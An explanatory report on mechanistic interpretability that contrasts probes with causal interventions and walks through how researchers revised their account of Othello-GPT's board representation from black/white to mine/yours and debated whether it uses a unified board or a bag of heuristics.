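# Documented cases where trained networks used algorithms researchers did not anticipate

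## What does it mean for a trained network to use an algorithm?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, so the network's builders do not write the steps it follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, try to work out those steps after training. They usually begin with a guess, and in several well-studied cases the guess was wrong or covered only part of what the network did.

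An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, and many algorithms can perform the same task. A child who adds 47 and 38 in columns starts with the units, gets 15, writes the 5 and carries the 1, then adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8, which makes the answer 85. Another child might have memorized all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers and recall that this one is 85. An examiner who sees only the answers can't tell which method each child used. The neuroscientist David Marr drew the same distinction in 1982 using a cash register. *Marr's Levels of Analysis* outlines his example, in which addition is the task, adding the least significant digits first and carrying is one algorithm for it, and wires and transistors are the implementation.

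Interfering with the children's work reveals the difference. If neither child may carry, the first now answers 75, while the second, who never carried, still answers 85.

Networks raise the same problem on a larger scale. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the extreme case, a machine that passes for intelligent because it has memorised a reply to every input. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe this "Blockhead" as how sceptics picture language models. Good test scores cannot show whether the sceptics are right. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, argue that inputs and outputs alone are not enough evidence of the mechanism that connects them.

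### How training sets the weights

A language model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. During training, a program compares each prediction with the token that really came next and computes a penalty, called the loss. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers choose the training text, the loss and the general layout of the network, but nobody specifies an algorithm such as adding in columns and carrying. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn.

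Any weights that produce the right sums give a low loss, whether they implement column addition, a table of answers or a method no textbook describes. Being able to inspect every weight does not help much in telling which method the network uses. One could write out the whole network as a single formula, but as Millière and Buckner point out, that formula would not explain why the network behaves as it does in a particular case. An explanation has to identify which of the network's many numbers matter and what they represent.

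### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in this report are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer first converts each token into a list of numbers called a vector. These numbers, and all the others it computes on the way to its output, are called activations. Activations change with every input, while weights stay fixed once training ends.

Each position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream. The network consists of layers, and each layer adds its output to that vector:

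new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Because each layer only adds to the vector, the final vector equals the starting vector plus the layers' contributions. Researchers can therefore split the final result into parts and attribute each part to a component.

Attention heads copy information from one position to another. A head computes a "query" vector at the current position, and a "key" and a "value" at each position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the head adds to the current position. Beckmann and Queloz give the example "A scared, winged creature". A head that matches nouns with their adjectives could copy information from "scared" and "winged" to the position of "creature", making "fly" a likelier next word than "debate".

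Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers consist of neurons and transform the vector at a single position. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and passes it through a simple function, which in the original transformer replaces negative results with zero. An active neuron adds its own fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. In an idealised example from Beckmann and Queloz, a neuron that is active when "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" occur together adds the information "in San Francisco".

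After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into logits, one score for each possible output. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities. A network that adds numbers might have one logit for each possible sum, and its answer is the sum with the highest logit.

### What a probe can show

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. Suppose they want to know whether a language model represents the word "these" as plural. They run many sentences through the model, save the activations, and label each example as singular or plural. Then they fit a linear probe, which is a weighted sum *w · x + b*, where *x* is the vector of activations, so that the result is positive for plurals and negative for singulars. If the probe also sorts new sentences correctly, the activations contain information about grammatical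 number. If it fails, the information may still be there in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

Even a perfect probe does not show whether the network uses the information. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not use it.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proved the point with a tiny, hand-designed network. It adds three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, and computes three internal values along the way.

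| Internal value | What it holds | For the input 1, 2, 3 | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | *i + j* | 3 | 0 |
| B | *i + j + k* | 6 | 1 |
| C | *k* | 3 | 0 |

Suppose the output depends only on B, which adds all three numbers in one step. A probe on A still finds *i + j* with perfect accuracy, and a probe on C finds *k*. These results fit a researcher's guess that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third, but the guess is wrong because changing A from 3 to 50 leaves the answer at 6.

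In trained networks too, a probe can find information without showing that the network uses it. Elazar and colleagues removed the information a probe had found in a language model and measured how much the model's performance suffered, using the removal of randomly chosen directions as a control. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they concluded in 2021 that a probe's accuracy does not correlate with the property's importance to the task. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models in which probes gave informative readings, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. In Chameleon-7B, changing the activations along a single direction had a selective effect of about 33 percentage points. In BAGEL, neither that change nor a broader one had a selective effect, although the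 probe had looked equally promising.

### Interventions: patching and ablation

An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's activations to test whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the example of a model that represents "these" as plural. If the model relies on that representation, changing it to singular should make "apple" more likely to come next, relative to "apples".

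Interventions can show that a network uses information in its activations, because an edited activation affects the output only if later layers respond to it. A probe has its own weights and sits outside the network, so it can pick up information that no later layer uses.

Activation patching takes the new activations from another input. Millière and Buckner explain it with capital cities:

1. Run the model on "The capital of France is" and save its activations.
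2. Run it on "The capital of Germany is", for which it should answer "Berlin".
3. Run the Germany sentence again, but overwrite the activations of one component with those saved from the France sentence.

If the logit for "Paris" now rises relative to the one for "Berlin", that component carries information relevant to the answer. Researchers repeat the test on each component to find where this information travels.

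Patching can also test whether a network follows a complete procedure. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that adds three numbers, and the hypothesis that it computes the sum of the first two at some location before adding the third. If the network runs on (1, 2, 3) and then on (4, 5, 6), and the hypothesis is right, moving the activations at that location from the second run into the first should produce 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. But the result would also be 12 if the location held the sum of the *last* two numbers, since 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. The test therefore has to cover many pairs of inputs. With (4, 5, 9) as the second input, for example, the result would be 12 under the first hypothesis and 15 under the other.

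Ablation removes a component, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average. When a text contains "the cat sat on the mat" and later reaches "The cat" again, some attention heads, known as induction heads, attend to the word that followed "cat" the first time and raise the logit of "sat". If researchers switch off such a head and the model becomes worse at continuing repeated phrases, the head contributed to that ability. Barez and colleagues report that such ablations confirmed the role of induction heads in small transformers without MLP layers. An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because another component may do the same job.

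These tests give the phrase "uses an algorithm" a fairly exact meaning. Some philosophers once thought it enough that the states of a system could be matched one by one with the states of a computation. Critics replied that such matches are too easy to find. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, therefore add a requirement about interventions:

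τ(Run(*L* after change *i*)) = Run(*H* after change ω(*i*))

Here *L* is the network and *H* the proposed algorithm. The function τ translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, and ω translates a change in the network into the matching change in the algorithm. Changing the network and then translating its activations must give the same values as making the matching change in the algorithm. The child who adds in columns meets this condition for column addition, but the child with the memorised table does not.

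Trained networks often meet the condition only partly. In a 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues tested two language networks on difficult logical inferences about sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". The better network, which got 88% right, partly matched a step-by-step logical procedure. The other got 46% right and showed no such match.

### Three ways a guess can miss

A guess about a network's algorithm consists of some quantities and some steps. Either can be wrong, and so can the assumption that the network uses a single algorithm.

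A network may follow the steps researchers expect but represent the problem in different terms. One small network described by Geiger, Harding and Icard takes four inputs, checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, and then compares the results. It uses two neurons to check the first pair. One holds the amount by which the first input exceeds the second, the other holds the amount by which the second exceeds the first, and the inputs match when the two values are equal. A researcher who looked only for a single neuron that stands for "the first two inputs match" would miss these steps.

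A network may also follow a different procedure from the one researchers guessed. The three-number network in the table above computed the quantities in the guess but produced its answer in a different way.

Finally, a network may have no single procedure for a task. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as mixtures of memorised fragments, word statistics, shallow rules of thumb and more general mechanisms. For example, a network might recall small sums but calculate large ones. No single algorithm would then describe how it adds, and an experiment on small sums could mislead researchers about how it handles large ones.

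A documented case requires a recorded expectation or earlier account, such as a hypothesis in a paper or a published explanation of the same kind of network, and later evidence from inside the network that counts against it. Surprise is not enough, because almost any discovery can seem surprising after the fact. Odd outputs alone do not qualify either, because they may not show which algorithm the network used, just as correct answers did not distinguish the two children. The documented cases come from a transformer trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, small networks that add numbers on a circle, language models that do sums, and networks that choose chess moves.

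## Does Othello-GPT record black and white, or mine and theirs?

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with two black and two white discs on the four centre squares, and black moves first. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The player then flips the trapped discs. For example, if four squares in a row are empty, white, white and black, black can play on the empty square and turn both white discs black. Once placed, a disc stays on its square, but it can change colour many times, sometimes because of a move on the far side of the board.

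In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on Othello games without showing it the board. Its input was a list of the squares the players had filled, in order, with one token for each of the 60 playable squares. Its output was a score for each square as the next move. The input did not include the colours of the discs, the rules, or which squares are next to each other, such as B4 and C4.

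Othello-GPT has eight layers with eight attention heads each, and its residual stream is 512 numbers wide. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) gives its size as 25.3 million weights, which is tiny compared with most language models. It was trained on 20 million games in which a program chose every move at random from the legal ones, so it learned to predict legal moves rather than good ones. On new games, its top-scoring move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

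Memorised games cannot explain that result. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, yet the new copy predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time on sequences that were not in its training data.

### What the first probes found

If the network was not recalling games, it may have been tracking the board. To test this, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations.

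Even at the best layer, linear probes misclassified 20.4% of the squares, compared with 26.7% on a network with random weights, so training seemed to have added little. The researchers then tried a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer. Its error rate fell to 1.7% after the seventh layer, while on the random network it stayed above 25%. They concluded that Othello-GPT represented the board, but that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

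A nonlinear probe can do calculations of its own, a problem that a linear probe mostly avoids. In a March 2023 blog post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda described the extreme case: a probe powerful enough to read the list of moves from the activations and work out the board from scratch. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still repeats this caution about the original experiment.

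Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses the board state that the probe detects by editing that state in the network's activations. To change a disc on E6 from white to black, for example, they adjusted the activations in small steps that each moved the probe's output further toward "black", and repeated this at each later layer. Then they checked whether the network's predictions fitted the new board. If the new board had eight legal moves, they took the network's eight top-scoring moves and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves missed.

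Across 1,000 test positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors after the edit, compared with 2.68 without it when scored against the same altered boards. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. The probe had therefore found something the network used to choose moves.

Together, the two findings seemed to contradict the linear representation hypothesis, a common working assumption in interpretability. It holds that networks represent each property as a direction among their activations, so a weighted sum can read the property and adding a vector can change it. Othello-GPT appeared to use a board that no weighted sum could read. According to Nanda, Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field, predicted that the nonlinear probe was doing a calculation on top of a simpler linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the Othello-GPT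 paper, thought the representation really was nonlinear.

### How one neuron suggested new labels

Nanda suspected that the techniques were too powerful for the job and started with a much narrower question. He took the first 30 moves of a game and made a second version, changing only the last move so that the square he labelled C0 became illegal instead of legal. He then patched individual neurons from the original run into the altered one. Patching a single neuron, number 1393 in layer 5, restored about 75% of the lost score for C0.

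Nanda next looked at the positions in which this neuron was most active. The two squares that mattered, D1 and E2, continue the diagonal that starts at C0. In some positions D1 was white and E2 black, and in others the colours were reversed. Within a game, the neuron tended to respond on every other move. The pattern made sense once he reversed the colours on alternate moves, so that they showed whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. D1 then always held an opposing disc and E2 one of the player's own. With C0 empty, the player could trap the disc on D1 by playing at C0.

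Neel Nanda wrote in his notes at the time, "Omg idea! Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based". He trained one linear probe on positions with black to move and another on positions with white to move. Both were almost perfectly accurate. Each also worked fairly well on the other's positions after he swapped the black and white labels, and the directions the two probes had learned were nearly opposite.

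The blog post reported edits on only a handful of examples. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) gave a fuller test. It used the same trained network as Li and colleagues and changed only the labels. A square was labelled "mine" if it held a disc of the player to move, "yours" if it held an opponent's disc, and "empty" otherwise. A black disc is therefore "mine" when black is to move and "yours" one move later, even if nobody has flipped it.

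The table gives the percentage of squares that each kind of probe classified correctly at four of the layers.

| Probe and labels | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.9 | 74.4 |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 88.6 | 96.3 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 94.8 | 98.3 | 99.4 | 99.5 |

With the new labels, the simplest kind of probe beat the nonlinear one at every layer. (The black/white figures are somewhat lower than the roughly 80% that Li and colleagues' error rates imply, but the gap between the two sets of labels is far larger than that difference.)

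Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, replicated the result with almost the same numbers on an eight-layer network they trained themselves. The accuracy of linear probes stayed at about 75% when they classified squares as black or white, but rose from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last three when they classified squares as mine or yours.

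In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are the natural labels for discs in Othello. If every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same. A network that predicts moves for both sides can therefore use one set of patterns with these labels, instead of the two it would need with black and white. People watching a game tend to think in terms of black and white because those are the colours they see. Nanda and colleagues warn that assuming a network does the same risks "projecting our preconceptions" onto it.

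### Why a weighted sum cannot recover colour

It may seem odd that such a small change matters so much. Anyone who can tell whose disc it is and whose turn it is can work out the colour, and the network has both pieces of information. The difficulty lies in how they combine:

| Does the disc belong to the player to move? | Is white to move? | Is the disc black? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |
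| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |

The disc is black when exactly one of the first two answers is "yes". Logicians call this relation exclusive-or, and no weighted sum can compute it. To see why, let *m* be 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and 0 otherwise, and let *t* be 1 if white is to move and 0 otherwise. A linear probe that reads colour from these two features would need weights *a* and *b* and a constant *c* such that

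*am + bt + c*

is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The first and last rows require *a + c* > 0 and *b + c* > 0, which add up to *a + b + 2c* > 0. The middle rows require *a + b + c* < 0 and *c* < 0, which add up to *a + b + 2c* < 0. Both cannot be true, so no such weights exist.

A probe with a hidden layer can work out a disc's color from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. One hidden neuron can respond to "mine, with black to move" and another to "not mine, with white to move", and the disc is black if either is active. Nanda speculated that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe had learned something like this. If so, Olah was right that the network supplied two simple features and the probe combined them.

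The same explanation accounts for the 75% figure. Whether a square is empty does not depend on whose turn it is, so a linear probe can identify empty squares under either set of labels. A game begins with 60 empty squares and fills one per move, so on average slightly under half of the board is empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right about 73% of the time.

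Li and colleagues' measurements were sound, and they were right that no simple linear code for black and white existed, but they looked for the wrong quantity. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes gravity. If one of its neurons holds the square of the distance between two objects, it records distance nonlinearly but records squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law, linearly.

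### Changing a disc by adding a vector

To check that the network uses "mine" and "yours", Nanda and colleagues repeated the editing experiment. Their edit was much simpler than the original:

*x′ = x + αp*

Here *x* is the residual stream, *p* is the probe's direction for the desired label on one square, and *α* sets the size of the change. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square at every layer. They used Li and colleagues' 1,000 test positions and counted errors the same way.

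| Edit | Average errors when flipping a disc |
|---|---|
| None | 2.72 |
| Gradient editing through the nonlinear probe | 0.12 |
| Adding one linear direction | 0.10 |

Each wrong move counts as two errors, since an illegal move in the network's list takes the place of a legal one. An average of 0.10 errors therefore means about one wrong move in every 20 positions. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction worked even better, with an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the edit.

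The new account also explains why the older edits worked. The list of moves determines whose turn it is, so editing the activations until the nonlinear probe's output for a single square changes from white to black can work by changing "mine" to "yours" or the reverse. Gradient editing probably changed the same feature, but less directly.

The effect of an edit depends on which layers researchers change. Nanda and colleagues had to edit enough layers before the predictions followed. Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time. They took two alternative moves from the same position, ran the network on the second, and changed the activations so that the probe reported the board after the first. They then compared the resulting scores with those the first move produced. The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had no visible effect on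 the predictions, although the probes there were about 99.5% accurate. By that depth the network has probably already used the board to score the moves.

Results from their smallest networks give an even clearer reason to be cautious about probes. A network with one layer and one attention head predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read much of the board from one-layer networks. But editing the board representation inside these networks did not change their predictions in the expected way. A network with four layers and one head did respond to the edits, much as the eight-layer network had.

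*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports a test of whether Othello-GPT holds a second copy of the board that these probes missed. A linear probe after layer 5 reached 99.4% accuracy. The researchers then deleted the two directions it used for each square and trained a new linear probe on what was left. The new probe's accuracy was 33%, no better than picking one of the three labels at random. This makes a second linear copy at that layer unlikely, though a linear probe could not rule out a copy in some other form.

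### How much of the board can be guessed?

The meaning of a probe's 99% accuracy depends on how well a probe could do without the network. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) re-examines several well-known probing results with this in mind, including both accounts of Othello-GPT.

The hard part of following a game of Othello is keeping track of the flips, so Garg built predictors that never simulate them. The simplest used only the move number and the position of the square, and classified 62% of squares correctly. Adding information about the last few moves raised this to 66%. The best version also used which player had placed each disc and how long ago, which is in effect the board with no discs flipped. It classified 80% of squares correctly when the labels were black, white and empty, and 81% when they were mine, theirs and empty.

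A probe has to beat this "floor" to show that the network tracks flips. Garg measured how much of the remaining distance each probe covered:

share recovered = (probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

The 1 in the formula stands for perfect accuracy, which is possible in principle because the moves determine the board completely.

The linear probe for black and white scored 74%, below the floor, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. A linear probe for mine and theirs scored 99%, closing 92% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. Most of the information that depends on knowing which discs have flipped was therefore present in the network in linear form.

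Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white reached 89% accuracy, which gives a share of 45%. This probably understates how well such probes can do, because Garg trained on only about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original study, and describes the accuracies as lower bounds. With the same formula, Li and colleagues' best accuracy of 98.3% gives a share of more than 90%. Their probe therefore did recover a board with flips, even if it had to combine "mine" with the turn to do so.

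The floor also depends on what the simple predictor can use. If it had a rough rule for guessing which discs flip, it would score higher, leaving less accuracy to attribute to the network.

### Do the squares share a common code?

Linear probes describe the board with 192 separate directions, one for each of three possible labels on each of 64 squares. This description doesn't show how "mine on D3" is related to "mine on D4" or "yours on D3". In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) tested whether the directions are built from common parts.

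Their probe learns one vector *r* for each square and one vector *f* for each label. It also learns how to convert the network's activations into a grid of numbers, *B*. The score for label *c* on square *s* is

*score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c*

The probe multiplies each number in the grid by one number from the square's vector and one from the label's vector, then adds up the results. It uses the same "mine" vector for all 64 squares, so it can succeed only if the network's encodings of the squares have a lot in common.

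This probe was again about 99% accurate, using 52 numbers per square and only two per label. It had 56,582 adjustable numbers, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probes. To check whether any method of compression would have done as well, Lee and colleagues used a standard technique to shrink the linear probes to about the same size, and accuracy dropped to 85%.

One axis of the learned label vectors separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separates the current player's discs from the opponent's. The learned square vectors partly reproduce the layout of the board, which the network was never given. For a typical square, about 60% of the most similar vectors belonged to squares that touch it.

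Some of that layout could have come from the probe or from regularities in the games. As a control, Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with artificial ones, in which every combination of square and label had its own random vector. The probe still classified 99% of squares correctly, but the layout of its square vectors was less like a board. The row and column distances between squares explained 24% of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 54% for Othello-GPT.

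Edits based on the new probe also worked, with close to zero errors even when the researchers changed several squares at once. But so did edits based on ordinary linear probes, so this does not show that the network stores squares and labels as separate parts, and Lee and colleagues say they do not claim that it does. Their probe shows that the 192 directions can be built from a smaller set of shared pieces. They leave open how those pieces relate to the steps Othello-GPT uses to work out the board.

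## How does Othello-GPT work out the board and the legal moves?

Someone with only a written list of moves would probably find the next legal ones by replaying the game on a board, flipping the trapped discs after each move, and then checking every empty square against the rules. Othello-GPT also represents the board, in a form that researchers can read and edit. But it can't replay the game as a person would, and it sometimes starts working out the legal moves before it has finished working out the board.

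An Othello game can last 60 moves, and the discs that a move flips depend on the colours left by earlier flips. Replaying a game therefore takes up to 60 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. Othello-GPT has eight layers, but Nanda and colleagues note that a transformer would need as many layers as the longest game has moves to update the board one move at a time.

Attention does not get around this limit. A layer can use only what lower layers computed at earlier positions, so it cannot use the board that the same layer has just computed for the previous move. If one layer could update the board for one move, the board after move 1 would be ready in the first layer and the board after move 8 in the eighth and last, so move 9 would need a ninth layer. On the forum LessWrong, a reader commenting on the post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues,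 2024) concluded that whatever the network copies from earlier moves has to be a board that is only partly worked out.

### Occupied and flipped squares

Empty squares are easy to find because a played square never becomes empty again. The network only has to check whether a square's token appears earlier in the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer do this by broadcasting each move to later positions.

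They established this from the weights. For each square, they calculated the vector that a first-layer head adds to the residual stream when it copies a move there, such as A4. They compared this vector with the probe's direction for "A4 is empty" using cosine similarity, which ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way to −1 for opposites. The average over the 60 playable squares was −0.862, so the heads write something close to "not empty". If this account is right, information about which squares are empty should be available as soon as the first attention heads have run. A probe that sorted squares into empty and occupied was 76.8% accurate just before those heads and 98.9% accurate just after them.

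Some heads attend only to moves by the player whose turn it is, and others only to the opponent's, so each head switches between the odd-numbered and even-numbered moves in the list at every new move. This fits a network that labels discs "mine" and "theirs". It also provides a first guess at the labels, since a disc starts out belonging to whoever placed it. Garg's predictor, which used who had placed each disc but ignored flips, was right about 80% of the time.

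To get the rest of the board, the network has to work out which discs each move flips. Nanda and colleagues trained another linear probe to identify the discs that the latest move had flipped. They scored it with F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses and is 100 for a perfect classifier. The score rose from 75 in layer 0 to 95 in layer 3 and 97 in layer 5 (the layers are numbered 0 to 7). The network also uses this information to predict moves. The researchers chose a flipped disc and subtracted the "flipped" direction for its square from the network's activations. The predictions then averaged 0.49 errors when scored against the board without that flip, compared with 1.69 when the researchers changed nothing.

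Nanda and colleagues had not expected this encoding. Replaying the game move by move would require the flipped discs, since they are the difference between one board and the next, but the network has too few layers to do this. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, Jim Maar proposes that attention layers copy the colour of each square from earlier moves, and calls this a rough approximation of what happens. Maar also developed a theory of how the MLP layers compute which discs flip, but then disproved it.

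### Legal moves that appear before the board

If the network worked out the board and then applied the rules to it, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this at every point in the game. They used their probes to find the first layer in which all 64 squares were right. They also converted each layer's residual stream into logits, as if it were the final layer's, and looked for the first layer in which the top-scoring moves were exactly the legal ones.

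From about move 30, Othello-GPT sometimes worked out the legal moves before the full board, and this became more common as the game went on. One possible reason is that the network needs only part of the board. The researchers therefore repeated the test, first requiring only 90% of the squares and then only the squares that make each legal move possible. The legal moves still often came first.

Othello-GPT still used its internal representation of the board late in the game, when a shortcut such as "this square is empty and has opposing discs around it" might have been enough. Few squares are empty by then, and each is more likely to be a legal move. When the researchers edited the representation after move 30, the network's predictions averaged 0.11 errors against the altered board, compared with 1.99 without the edit.

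The network seems to have at least one way to find legal moves besides the two-stage process. Nanda and colleagues suggest that several circuits may work in parallel, or that early layers may make an initial prediction that later layers refine using the board. The probes also become less accurate near the end of the game. The experiments do not show whether the shortcuts make a perfect board unnecessary or the network learned them because it has trouble computing the board at that stage.

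### Rules for particular squares

Lin and colleagues looked for the steps themselves. One neuron in layer 1, number 421, follows a rule that they worked out in detail:

If A4 was the last move, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs".

The four squares form a line, and D4 is one of the centre squares, so it always holds a disc. Whoever played A4 is now the opponent of the player to move. If the move trapped discs along this line, they now belong to that opponent, so the rule gives the right result.

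But the rule doesn't depend on the discs' colours. Suppose B4 already held one of the opponent's discs and A4 was a legal move only because it flipped discs on a diagonal. Nothing on the line flips, and C4 may still belong to the player to move, but the neuron pushes it toward "theirs". Lin and colleagues found that the network takes longer to settle on the right labels in such cases, with later layers correcting the mistake. More generally, the labels on many squares swing back and forth in the early layers, as one would expect if the network were adding up the outputs of many unreliable rules.

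Neurons for particular squares also seem to be involved in choosing moves. In Othello, 1,036 patterns of discs make a move legal. Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that recognised groups of these patterns almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 99 out of 100. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75% of the patterns. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which can help because, for example, nobody can reach a corner in the first few moves.

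Lin and colleagues' best guess was that the whole algorithm is "a bag of independent heuristics", although they could not rule out a compact algorithm working alongside it. The ablations only modestly supported this guess. Removing a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5%, while removing one in layer 7 raised it by 15%. They suggest that the layer 7 neurons even out the scores, since every legal move was equally likely in the training games.

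### How much of the network do the rules explain?

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* extends this work from selected neurons to all of them. For each neuron, the researchers trained a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions. The questions could concern the contents of a square, the last move, or the discs it flipped. Every path through the tree that leads to high activation can be read as a rule, such as "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine".

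In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). When the researchers replaced the well-explained neurons across whole layers with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Performance dropped sharply when they instead removed those neurons or fixed them at their average activations. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute.

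In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether a neuron matters only for its own rule. H3, for instance, might be legal because of a diagonal in one position and because of a row in another. They set the neurons for the diagonal to zero in both kinds of position. The table gives the results for the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 block.

| Effect on the move's probability | Legal because of the neurons' own pattern | Legal because of a different pattern |
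|---|---|---|
| Average drop, in percentage points | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Cases where it fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Cases where it fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The neurons clearly matter more for their own pattern, but the average drop was only twice as large. In about two-thirds of cases, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability without the neurons for its pattern, so other parts of the network must contribute to the prediction. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 also lack a good description, either because their rules are longer than the trees allow or because they do not follow rules of this kind.

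The trees also take the true board as their input. A neuron in layer 5 that responds to "D1 is theirs and E2 is mine" could be applying a rule to a board that earlier layers have already worked out, so rule-based neurons in the later layers are what we would expect under the two-stage account. The stronger evidence for a bag of heuristics comes from the earlier layers, where rules like the one for A4 help to build the board. That evidence doesn't settle the question either, and Maar regards the thesis results as possible mild evidence against the heuristics account.

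### One model of the game or many local rules?

The two readings are less opposed than they sound. Another comment on Lin and colleagues' post pointed out that a short program for finding legal moves, with a few nested loops, becomes a long series of local checks when run. A transformer would have to make these checks in parallel, and an observer could easily mistake them for unrelated rules. The important question is whether a short description generates them all. The A4 rule seems unlikely to come from such a description, because it misfires where an exact check would not, and Lin and colleagues found that it does not carry over to similar lines elsewhere on the board.

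The network's representation of the board looks much more unified. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained networks of the same size on pairs of games, usually ordinary Othello and a variant. One variant changes which discs a player flips. Another removes trapped discs instead of flipping them and has a different rule for legal moves. When a network played a variant, the researchers could edit its board with a probe trained on ordinary Othello almost as well as with one trained on the variant. This suggests that the network doesn't keep a separate board for each game, as it might if it learned a separate bag of rules for each.

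In a third variant, the researchers kept the rules the same but scrambled the tokens so that each one stood for a different square. The network learned the same arrangement of probe directions in both versions, but in different orientations. The cosine similarity between the two sets of directions was 0.03 at first and rose to 0.98 after a rotation that aligned them as closely as possible, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned by the same method.

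Chawla and colleagues also found the part of a network that controls which game's rules it follows. Some openings are legal in both ordinary Othello and the variant with different flips, but lead to different boards. On these openings, an MLP layer and one attention head in the middle of the network carry much of the information about which game is being played. By changing the activations of this small circuit, the researchers could shift the network's predictions toward either game. Of the probability on moves legal in only one game, ordinary Othello's share rose from 48% to 68% when they shifted the predictions toward ordinary Othello, and fell to 1% when they shifted them toward the variant.

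The sharing has limits with the variant that removes discs. Long sequences that fit both games almost never occur in training, and on such sequences the network settled on ordinary Othello early. Probes for the ordinary board were about 99% accurate, while probes for the variant's board were only 67% accurate. *MetaOthello* shows that a network can use one board format for games with different rules, but the network could still fill in that board with many local rules.

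*From States to Dynamics* reports a test in which Othello-GPT generated 1,000 games on its own, drawing each move at random according to its predicted probabilities. In 885 of the games, every move was legal. The other 115 contained an illegal move, which works out to about one first violation per 500 moves. This is more than the 0.01% error rate for top-scoring moves because random draws sometimes pick unlikely ones.

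They also took games of random legal moves and replaced single moves with illegal ones. Some of these landed on occupied squares, some trapped no discs, and some would have been legal only for the other player. A linear probe on the layer 5 activations distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. A second probe, which also classified the type of violation, was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did worst on moves to occupied squares, the easiest violation for a person to spot.

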